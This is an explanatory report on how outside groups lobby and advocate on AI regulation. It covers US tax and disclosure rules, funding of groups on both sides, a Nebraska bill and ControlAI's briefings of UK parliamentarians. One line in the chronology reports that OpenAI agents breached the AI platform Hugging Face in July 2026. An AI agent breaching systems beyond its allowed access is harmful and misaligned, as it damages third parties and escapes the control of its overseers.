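# Advocacy and lobbying on AI from outside government and the AI companies

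## What is outside advocacy, and who does it on AI?

Outside advocacy on AI is when people who work for neither a government nor an AI company try to change AI law or the way AI companies are run. They brief legislators, draft bills, answer official consultations, organise the public, spend money on elections, go to court and press companies directly. They include charities, trade associations, unions, investors and private citizens. Some want stricter rules, up to a ban on the most capable systems, while others want lighter rules or a single national rule in place of many state ones.

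Most of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these companies' safety practices, but Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI with President Trump, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That left two questions open in Washington at the end of 2026: whether to bind the companies by statute, and whether such a statute should include pre-emption, which means overriding or forbidding state laws on the same matter.

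Advocacy includes more than lobbying. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from a careers charity that wants more people to enter the field, divides the work into meeting decision makers, building coalitions with other groups, getting the public to act, and shaping public opinion. According to the guide, winning arguments is a smaller part of the job than outsiders suppose, and advocates spend more of their time working out who makes a decision, who that person listens to, and what goals the two sides already share.

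### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Direct lobbying is communicating with legislators, their staff or officials to influence a specific measure. Grassroots lobbying is asking members of the public to press legislators or officials about such a measure. US tax law defines both terms precisely because it limits how much lobbying a charity may do. eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* is a federal regulation for charities that have chosen to have their lobbying measured by what they spend. Under it, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages recipients to act, for instance by telling them to contact a legislator, printing a telephone number or supplying a petition. Naming the recipient's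 own representative can count as encouragement.

The IRS, the US tax authority, also has a looser one-sentence definition of grassroots lobbying, which covers any effort to influence legislation by affecting public opinion. On its own, this would include a newsletter article that praises a bill, but the regulation doesn't count such an article as grassroots lobbying if it has no call to action.

One example of direct lobbying on AI is a letter of 16 September 2026 from twenty organisations to the leaders of the US Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The Senate was then working on a federal framework for AI. The organisations asked that the framework give the government power to set binding safety standards, require independent audits of advanced models, and leave states free to add their own rules. They named no bill, so their demands might not count as a specific proposal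 under tax law, but they were plainly lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word.

An advertising campaign in June 2026 is an example of grassroots lobbying. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a federal AI bill that would pre-empt some state laws. Roll Call reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. The group may well have lobbied her directly too, but the advertisements put the same request to her voters.

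Design It For Us' *Tell Congress* is harder to classify. It is an online form that members of the public can use to ask congressional leaders for safety standards, embedded auditors and a regulator able to block dangerous models. It plainly encourages action, but it names no bill. The tax regulation has a comparable example, a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America", which is not lobbying because the slogan isn't tied to a particular proposal. The form's demands are much more specific than that slogan, and it could be classified either way.

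Plenty of advocacy is not lobbying under these rules. A charity is not lobbying when it gives a legislator a paper on a problem without taking a view on any specific bill or proposal, or when it sends an agency its own draft of the rules to implement a law already in force. But a leaflet asking people to vote yes on a ballot measure is direct lobbying, because the voters are then the legislature.

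### Where the line falls between outside and inside

An outside advocate tries to change a decision without being an employee of the government or company that makes it. An inside role is a job in a government or an AI company with some direct part in its decisions. Whether someone is an outside advocate therefore depends on the decision. Alex Bores, for example, has an inside role as a member of the New York State Assembly, but he was an outside advocate when he signed the September letter to the U.S. Senate.

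People also move between government and outside advocacy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, previously worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former congressman. 80,000 Hours thinks moving from government into advocacy is easier than moving back.

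Some advocates are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. A trade association employs its own staff and trains no models, but AI companies may be among its members and fund it. Although it is formally an outside advocate, readers can sensibly treat its positions as those of its members. An investor in an AI company is outside Congress, but whether they are also outside the company depends on the size and terms of their holding. An investor who sits on the board, or can replace it, has a direct part in the company's decisions.

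Groups that take money from an AI company are the most awkward case, because their names may not reveal it. Medicine has had this problem for longer. *The Changing Patterns of Group Politics in Britain* (Grant, 2008) draws on research into British patients' groups, 34 per cent of which accepted sponsorship from the private sector, including drug companies. As the groups became more influential, the companies moved from general charitable giving to funding chosen projects with chosen groups. In 2007 the Alzheimer's Society joined a drug company in a court case over the refusal to provide a drug on the National Health Service. None of this proves that sponsorship bought the groups' opinions, and the Alzheimer's Society had its own reasons to want the drug. Sponsorship does affect which groups can afford to be heard, though Grant allows that it can help small groups with few resources.

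Some AI groups respond to suspicion about their funding by refusing money from certain sources. Encode accepts nothing from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. According to Longterm Wiki, Secure AI Project bans corporate and foreign-government funding, but that site is machine-written and so is only weak evidence. These rules only remove doubts about the excluded sources. Foundations have aims too, and one of Encode's funders, the Future of Life Institute, itself campaigns on AI.

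Academics who testify are outside advocates if they are trying to change the decision, but whether they are lobbying can depend on who asked for their advice. The tax regulation exempts technical advice that a legislative body or committee has requested in writing. Testimony against a pending bill that an organisation submits on its own initiative is direct lobbying. A reply to a single staff member's written request for more information is usually direct lobbying too if it takes a view on the bill, because the request did not come from a legislative body or committee.

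### Who takes the decisions

Outside advocates have only informal power, so they can achieve their goals only through people with formal power. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to policy careers, distinguishes formal power, such as the legal authority to fund, regulate or sue, from informal power, which comes from setting agendas and giving trusted advice.

**Legislators** can introduce a bill, amend it, hold hearings on it or let it die. They can also put a provision into a larger bill that has to pass. Encode credits itself with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requiring positive action by the president for any launch of a nuclear weapon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a president's veto takes 67 senators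 and 290 representatives. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but would struggle to get 67. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes a group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, who plan to have independent experts brief them.

**A governor or president** can sign a bill or veto it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and signed another, SB 53, within a year. A president can also issue executive orders, propose a budget and direct agencies, sometimes within hours, but cannot create a statute.

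**Agencies** write the rules that carry out statutes. At the Department of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may export, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company and sue it for deceptive claims. An advocate can ask an agency to tighten or loosen a rule, or to open an investigation.

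**Courts and attorneys general** enforce existing law. An outside group can sue, file an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case), or take its evidence to a state attorney general. When OpenAI set out to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated, and outside groups briefed both offices.

**Company boards** can adopt a safety policy, admit outside testers or delay a release without a law requiring it. Advocates have no vote on these boards, so they try to influence the people a company depends on. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices and publishes the results, and a campaign called QuitGPT calls for a consumer boycott.

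### Insider and outsider groups

Political scientists divide advocacy groups into insiders and outsiders. *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, by Marsh, Toke and colleagues, credits the distinction to the British scholar Wyn Grant, who set it out in 1978. Insider groups have close access to officials, who consult them regularly. Outsider groups lack this access, some because they don't have the standing to get it, others because their cause or manner shuts them out, and a few, such as Amnesty International, because they prefer to keep their distance.

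"Insider" can describe how officials treat a group (its status) or how the group behaves (its strategy). In *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (1994), Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin objected that the typology conflates them. Grant continued to defend it, with reservations. In *Pressure Politics* (2004), he found that it still had some validity, partly because big business still practised the older insider politics while newer forms of protest grew alongside it. In *Pressure Groups* (2005), he looked at the argument that outsider groups can set the political agenda, and noted growing cooperation between Britain's main farming union and a more militant farmers' group.

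The 1994 objection seems right, and for AI it is simplest to use "insider" and "outsider" to describe tactics. Insider tactics are private, cooperative work with decision makers, while outsider tactics put public pressure on them through media, protests, boycotts or elections. Anyone can use either, whoever employs them. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees used an outsider tactic when they signed a letter against the company's work on military targeting. OpenAI used insider tactics in June 2026. It published a blueprint for federal law in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) recounts in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This was not outside advocacy, because the company was speaking for itself, although the content overlapped with what outside groups wanted. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal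 action* supports incident reporting and independent audits. The company disagrees with the September signatories about how much more states may add, because it fears a patchwork of state rules.

Encode uses both kinds of tactic, which can conflict. It negotiates over bills in private and has opposed OpenAI in public. In 2025 OpenAI had a subpoena served on Encode's general counsel at his home during dinner, and the story went viral. According to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, she then had to decide how hard to push back against a company she would need to negotiate with for years.

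### The main organisations

Most groups mix their methods, so the grouping below goes by what each is best known for.

| Main method | Organisation | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Working on legislation | Encode | Disclosure and audit duties for frontier developers; no federal block on state AI laws |
| | Secure AI Project | A legal duty on large developers to publish safety protocols; protection for whistleblowers |
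| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Binding federal safety standards that states may exceed |
| | AI Policy Network | Federal policy that prepares for AI at or above human level |
| | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Federal action against catastrophic and national-security risks |
| Campaigning for a halt or ban | ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability |
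| | PauseAI | An international pause on training the most powerful systems |
| Watchdog work | The Midas Project | Exposure of AI companies' political tactics and retreats from safety policies |
| | Public Citizen | Enforceable consumer protection, and less corporate power over government |
| Litigation and legal pressure | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | AI companies held to their legal duties |
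| Child safety | Common Sense Media | Limits on what chatbots may do with children |
| Unions | AFL-CIO | A say for workers in how employers use AI |
| | SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay when AI copies a performer |
| Campaigning for lighter rules | Build American AI | One national framework in place of differing state laws |
| | Chamber of Progress | Fewer restrictions on developers; a trade group that technology companies fund |
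| | TechNet | A national standard that pre-empts state AI laws; a trade association of technology companies |

Encode, Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media all signed the September 2026 letter, so they were active that autumn. We can't tell from the letter whether the other groups were active, because none of them had much reason to sign it. ControlAI and PauseAI want more than the signatories asked for, and the three groups that favor lighter rules want less.

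Groups on the same side often disagree. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomes the Obernolte-Trahan draft as a serious attempt but wants states to keep the lead, while the head of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposes it. After the November elections, the Tech Oversight Project urged Democrats to hold hearings with technology executives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Calls for a halt have also reached Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two bills that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Neither has become law.

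### Chronology

- **22 March 2023:** Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause
- **30 May 2023:** Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk
- **7 February 2024:** SB 1047 introduced in California
- **29 September 2024:** SB 1047 vetoed
- **1 July 2025:** US Senate strikes out a moratorium on state AI laws
- **29 September 2025:** SB 53 signed in California
- **28 October 2025:** California and Delaware attorneys general conclude their reviews of OpenAI's restructuring
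- **December 2025:** RAISE Act signed in New York
- **May 2026:** Illinois legislature passes SB 315, on audits of frontier developers
- **1 June 2026:** White House executive order on advanced AI
- **2 June 2026:** OpenAI's blueprint for federal law
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents breach the AI platform Hugging Face
- **16 September 2026:** Twenty organisations' letter to the Senate
- **23 and 24 September 2026:** Bills to ban superintelligence introduced in the Senate and House
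- **29 September 2026:** Voluntary accord between Trump and six technology companies
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress
- **19 November 2026:** House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched

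## What may an outside group legally do, and who pays for it?

Every American advocacy group must choose a legal form, which determines how much it may lobby and take part in elections. The form also largely determines whether the public can find out who funds it. Most groups in the AI dispute use one of the three forms below. Unions and trade associations are covered by their own paragraphs of the tax code, with rules similar to those for a 501(c)(4) group.

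| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Names not public; gifts are tax-deductible |
| 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group | No limit if it serves the group's social purpose | Some, but not as its main activity | Names usually not public; gifts are not deductible |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Names public |

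### How much a charity may lobby

US tax law bars charities from campaigning for or against candidates (Joint Committee on Taxation, *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, 2022), but allows some lobbying. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law gives no figure for "substantial", and Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's white paper, calls the test vague.

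A charity can replace this test with an exact one by filing a short IRS form, a step called the 501(h) election. Churches and private foundations can't make it. For other charities, the main benefit is certainty. The election also means that only spending counts toward the limit, so volunteers can spend weeks visiting legislators without using it up, apart from whatever the charity spends on organising them.

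The limit depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures". According to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*, these are all its payments in a year except investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its purposes, the sum is:

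- 20 per cent of the first $500,000: $100,000
- 15 per cent of the second $500,000: $75,000
- 10 per cent of the third $500,000: $50,000
- 5 per cent of the remaining $500,000: $25,000
- **Total: $250,000**

Grassroots lobbying, such as advertisements that ask people to call their senators, has its own limit within that total. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, puts it at 25 per cent of the overall limit, or $62,500 here. The charity may spend the whole $250,000 on direct lobbying. If it instead spends $150,000 on grassroots advertisements and nothing on direct lobbying, it is within the overall limit but $87,500 over the grassroots one. The tax on any excess is 25 per cent, so it owes $21,875. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

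Under this test, no charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying. The formula reaches that cap when a charity spends $17 million a year on its purposes. The $2 million charity can put 12.5 per cent of its spending into lobbying, while a charity that spends $100 million can put in only 1 per cent. Most specialist AI groups are closer in size to the smaller charity, so the limits are fairly generous for them.

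Much policy work doesn't count toward the limit. The most useful exemption is for non-partisan analysis, which can still take a side. Under the tax regulation, a charity can publish a study concluding that a particular AI bill should pass, provided the study presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. The charity must not send the study only to people who already agree, or use it to directly urge readers to contact their legislators. A charity may also speak to legislators about bills that would affect its own existence, powers or tax status. Lawsuits don't count toward the limit either, because they don't concern legislation.

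### Why campaigns use several forms at once

A 501(c)(4) group has much more freedom, and may lobby without limit in pursuit of its social purpose. Hillier (2026), in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, a blog series on technology companies' political influence, puts the limit on political activities at 49.9 per cent of the group's time, and wrongly counts lobbying towards it. The percentage isn't in the law. Lawyers infer a limit of roughly half from the requirement that the group be "primarily" engaged in promoting social welfare.

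Encode's work in Utah is an example of what a 501(c)(4) may do. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, a page aggregated from public filings, lists the group as one. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign account of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, who days later introduced an AI safety bill that Encode supported. A charity could not legally have made that gift. Encode could not have made it to a candidate for Congress either, because federal law bars corporations, including non-profit ones, from giving to federal candidates.

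The public usually can't see who funds a 501(c)(4). According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), tax-exempt groups reported their large donors to the IRS, which generally kept the names from the public. Since a rule change in 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have not had to send the IRS the names, though they must keep a record of them.

A super PAC must name its donors but can accept unlimited donations from them. Hillier traces this freedom to two 2010 court decisions. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent political spending, and in *SpeechNow.org*, an appeals court applied the same reasoning to limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. An ordinary political action committee may accept only $5,000 a year from each person.

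A campaign with enough money will therefore want all three. The charity uses tax-deductible gifts to pay for research and a limited amount of lobbying. The 501(c)(4) does the rest of the lobbying and runs advertisements about bills, and the super PAC rewards or punishes legislators at elections. Each has to pay for its own work. If a charity paid its staff to write election advertisements, it would be breaking the ban on electioneering, even if another group's name was on them.

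Pairing a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC can also hide donors whom the super PAC would otherwise have to disclose. A donor gives to the 501(c)(4), which passes the money to the super PAC, and the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as the source. Hillier describes Build American AI as the "public education" arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, and says that the cryptocurrency industry has a similar pair. Supporters of stricter AI rules also use 501(c)(4)s, such as Public First Action, to which Anthropic is a major donor.

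### What lobbying registers leave out

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act does not limit lobbying, but it requires groups that do enough of it to register and report. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the current thresholds. A group with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter.

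The Act also has a test for individuals. A lobbyist is a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Preparation counts towards the 20 per cent, including research intended for use in a meeting. If the director of a research institute calls ten Senate offices about an AI bill but spends only a tenth of her time on it, including preparation, she is not a lobbyist under the Act. The institute need not register if nobody else there is a lobbyist. A group that does have to register has 45 days to do so, according to the Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), and must then report its spending every quarter.

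The biggest omission from the lobbying register is donors. A group must name another organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying only if that organisation also helps to plan or supervise the work. A foundation could therefore pay for an entire lobbying programme, leave the decisions to the group and never appear in the register. The register also omits talks with many senior career officials. The Act covers political appointees and the highest ranks, but generally not the Senior Executive Service, the career managers who run much of the federal government. Advertisements aimed at the public don't count as lobbying contacts because no official receives them directly.

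Enforcement is slow. Between 2015 and 2024 the responsible prosecutor received 3,566 referrals about missing quarterly reports, and about 63 per cent were still pending at the end of that period. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that 21 per cent of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not properly disclosed their earlier government jobs.

The filings give a sense of scale. Encode reported $90,000 across three of its federal filings, according to Congress.wiki. The Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, reported $483,720 over nine filings starting in December 2023, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying records. OpenAI reported $2.22 million for the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). These totals are only roughly comparable, because some charities may use tax law's definition of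 lobbying rather than the Act's.

The European Union gets lobbyists to join its Transparency Register mainly by restricting access for those who don't, rather than through a legal duty. The European Commission's *Transparency register* describes it as a public database of organisations that try to influence EU law and policy, including their interests and budgets. Under the register's guidelines, commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists, and a group must register before it can speak at a public hearing of a European Parliament committee. An AI group that wants to work in Brussels can therefore hardly avoid registering.

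Outsiders can still influence EU policy without leaving much trace. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022) lists activities that the register doesn't cover, including chance encounters and replies to an institution's specific request for facts or expertise. An AI expert whom officials ask for technical advice could have real influence without registering. The European Parliament has also complained that the scheme covers only the institutions' most senior staff, according to Parltrack, which follows EU legislation. The people who draft the details of a rule usually rank lower. *Lobbying review*, by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, adds that the EU's own auditors found weak enforcement and missing data.

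Britain's register is much narrower, covering only consultant lobbyists, who lobby for a paying client. The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* explains that the 2014 Lobbying Act requires them to register if they pay value added tax and personally contact ministers or the civil servants who head departments. Anyone who lobbies for their own employer is exempt, so staff at Google or ControlAI can press a minister on AI without registering.

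The UK's Ethics and Integrity Commission heard that the country's lobbying register covers only 4 to 6 per cent of lobbying. Wingate reports in *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says* that the commission wants to replace it with a register of all lobbying, which would need a new act of Parliament. Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but these are scattered over dozens of web pages and leave out WhatsApp messages.

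### Where the money comes from

Groups that want stricter AI rules appear to depend on philanthropy, much of it from a few donors. Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. According to the Washington Examiner, recent tax filings show that grantmakers linked to Omidyar and to major Democratic donors still support it. Secure AI Project doesn't publish its donors, so the newspaper looked at where its staff had worked. The group's head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and its policy director worked there too. Their past jobs make a grant from Coefficient Giving plausible, but they aren't evidence of one.

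Having so few donors is a problem even if they never interfere. A group may avoid a position it expects its main funder to dislike, and it may have to close if that funder loses interest.

Groups that want lighter rules rely more on people and companies with money at stake. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Leading the Future claims to have $125 million, a large part of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trade associations get their money from members' dues, and the industry is still forming new associations. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* describes one, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which began in November 2025 and includes data-centre operators.

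Anthropic may have both principled and commercial reasons for its gift to Public First Action, which makes it hard to say that one side acts on ideals and the other on interests. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it is paying to promote, so its support may well be sincere. It could also gain if rivals had to pay for precautions that it already takes. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, present the election spending as a sign of divisions within the AI industry.

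Critics accuse each side of being a front for its donors. The Washington Examiner says Encode and Secure AI Project are using money and staff with ties to the left to divide Republican states from President Trump. Encode replied that it is non-partisan and works with both parties. Secure AI Project said that it supports legislators of both parties, and that so many elected officials approach it probably because the public overwhelmingly wants AI safety rules. Hillier makes a similar charge against the technology companies, arguing that 501(c)(4) groups let them pay for advocacy without a backlash from customers or scrutiny from shareholders.

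Some groups that favor lighter rules can answer that they never claimed to be independent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, tells legislators in its letters that it represents those firms and that a bill could affect them. Build American AI can't give that answer as easily, because the public can't learn anything about investors from its name. Neither can Tennesseans for AI Safety, whose name implies a local origin that it doesn't have. Encode and Secure AI Project run the group from Washington and San Francisco, according to the Washington Examiner. Tennesseans may well agree with the group, which cites a poll that it says shows this.

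The charge is hard to prove against either side. Public records sometimes show who paid a group, but not whether the money changed its position, because donors look for groups that already agree with them. Better evidence would be a group that reversed its position after a grant or kept quiet when its funder misbehaved, and none of these accusations includes an example of either.

### A small example: Nebraska

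In early January 2026, Encode and Secure AI Project hired the same law firm, within days of each other, to lobby in Nebraska. Together they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March, not counting staff time. The Washington Examiner calls this considerable for a state campaign, and it is about a fifth of what the $2 million charity in the earlier calculation could spend on lobbying in a year. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more on an election in the same state. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that they spent $250,765 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts before the May primary.

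The groups wanted LB 1083, a bill that Republican state senator Tanya Storer introduced on 15 January. It would have required frontier developers and the largest chatbot providers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state attorney general. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner finds it telling that the bill appeared days after the lobbyists registered. The groups clearly coordinated and intended to have a bill, but we can't tell from this whether they approached Storer or she approached them.

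The charge of left-wing backing poorly fits the bill's supporters at the 9 February hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists among them a Secure AI Project representative, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance. Nobody testified against the bill. The Washington Examiner quotes a general warning about conservatives who accept liberal money, but names no Nebraska group that did so.

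Opposition came later, when the trade association sent Storer a letter, CCIA (2026), on 18 March. Six days later the bill went to the full legislature with an amendment that replaced its entire text, including the duties on frontier developers, with another senator's bill on chatbots that imitate human relationships. The committee had backed the amendment 7–0. The timing is no better evidence of the letter's influence than it was of the lobbyists' influence in January. Some of the same conservative groups had testified for the replacement bill, and the committee may simply have preferred it.

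The legislature then killed the amended bill by postponing it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Three days earlier, the governor had approved a separate law on chatbot safety, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). The committee's chairman had introduced it at the governor's request.

We know this much about the two groups' spending because Nebraska's rules are in some ways stricter than the federal ones. The state law, reproduced by CounselStack, requires lobbyists to register before they start work and to name their client and their pay. The disclosures stop at the client, so anyone can look up that Secure AI Project paid for lobbying in Nebraska, but not who gave it the money.

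## Does meeting legislators change what they do?

Meetings with legislators can produce public statements, speeches and draft amendments, but there is little evidence that the meetings change votes. The question is hard to study because advocates choose whom to approach and legislators choose whom to see. When a legislator backs a group's bill after a meeting, the group may have persuaded her, or it may have gone to her because she already agreed.

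### Three accounts of how lobbying works

Political scientists have three main accounts of lobbying, and each gives an advocate different advice about whom to meet.

The first account treats lobbying as an exchange in which the lobbyist offers something the legislator wants, such as campaign money, for a vote or some other help. On this account, a group should concentrate on undecided legislators, whose votes are easiest to win, and on people with power over the bill, such as committee chairs. It would waste favours on anyone who already planned to vote its way. One weakness of this account is that openly trading money for votes is a crime, so neither side can hold the other to the bargain.

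The second account is that lobbyists persuade legislators by giving them information. Legislators are often unsure what a bill would do, and lobbyists usually know more about it. If so, lobbyists also have reason to meet undecided legislators and opponents who don't feel strongly. But legislators know that lobbyists have an interest in the outcome, so they have reason to believe only claims they can check or claims the lobbyist would suffer for getting wrong. A lobbyist who will need the same legislator's help next year, for example, has good reason to be accurate.

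Neither account easily explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright suggested in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) that groups lobby their allies to stop opponents from winning them over. Hall and Deardorff gave a simpler explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A legislator cares about many issues but has limited staff time. Lobbyists who supply research, political intelligence and drafting reduce the staff time she needs to work on their issue, so she does more of it.

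Suppose an office has 40 hours a month for bills of its own choosing, and an amendment on AI would take 30 of them. A legislator who cares about both AI and housing may decide against the amendment because it would leave too little time for housing. If an advocacy group does 25 hours of the work, her office spends only five, and she may go ahead without having changed her mind. The same offer is no use to a legislator who opposes the amendment, because he doesn't want to spend even five hours on it. Hall and Deardorff therefore predict that groups will mostly help their allies, and that the help will lead those allies to do more rather than change how anyone votes.

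A British MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, among others, for help preparing, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). PauseAI's help may have improved the speech, but it isn't evidence that the group changed the MP's views.

### How a briefing works

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. She described her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and later in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. These are an advocate's own accounts, so they are better evidence of what she did than of why legislators agreed.

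She began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow and didn't reach many people. She then wrote to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She recommends reading what a parliamentarian has said in Parliament and finding out their role in their party before meeting them. Party mattered less than she expected, and less than a background in computer science or earlier work on a related law or on a problem that needs countries to cooperate, such as climate change.

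**Reaching the legislator or their staff.** MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to research AI, so a 45-minute briefing is useful to them. If an office doesn't reply, García Martínez keeps writing, and she reports that nobody has been angry about it.

In Britain she could usually meet the legislators themselves, and only 14 of her 140 introductory briefings were with staff alone. ControlAI's American team has had less direct access, meeting 18 members of Congress in about nine months but staff at more than 90 congressional offices. What a member of Congress learns from a briefing therefore often depends on how well an aide relays it.

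Lobbyists commonly leave legislators a page or two that sets out the problem and the request. García Martínez brings the 2023 statement on extinction risk, with its list of signatories, and a few newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. She starts with the statement because a legislator has little reason to take a stranger's word that AI could kill everyone. When people object that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment, she replies that independent scientists signed too, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She avoids jargon because a legislator who signs something must be able to explain it to colleagues and voters.

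One parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now raises possible next steps earlier in meetings. She also advises deciding beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential and which the group could give up. ControlAI treated the word "extinction" in its statement as essential, although the first staffers and MPs who saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign.

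At the end of the meeting she asks whether a colleague might be interested, and she later returns to advise on particular initiatives. Parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she pays little attention to compliments. She looks for actions that require some commitment, such as introducing her to a colleague, sponsoring an event or signing the statement.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

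The fullest assessment of the campaign is an Effective Altruism Forum post that lgonza co-wrote. It dates the first cold outreach to December 2024, when ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, but García Martínez puts the first briefings in September 2024 and the start of systematic work in November. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff worked on the UK Parliament.

By 5 May 2026 the group had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories. Of the signatories, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, according to ControlAI.

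ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement that the 125 signatories endorsed doesn't call for one. In it, they cited the experts' warning about extinction, declared that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Some signatories have since called for a ban, but signing the statement doesn't show that all 125 support one.

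Of the politicians who had a meeting and didn't already support the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed afterwards. This excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. Even if all 160 meetings were with uncommitted politicians, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 signatories must have signed some other way. The evaluation attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. In May 2025 the rate was about one in three. It may have risen because the pitch improved, or because signing became easier once colleagues had done it. Later meetings may also have included more sympathetic politicians, since existing supporters were making introductions.

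García Martínez believes that the campaign began to spread by itself once it had 40 to 50 supporters. The published totals don't clearly show this. The campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026 and 125 in early May. In late July, Ahmed (2026) still put the number at more than 125 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, as did the Labour MP Alex Sobel in his own article arguing for action. But ControlAI may have moved on from collecting signatures to promoting legislation.

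#### Debates and the "kill switch" amendment

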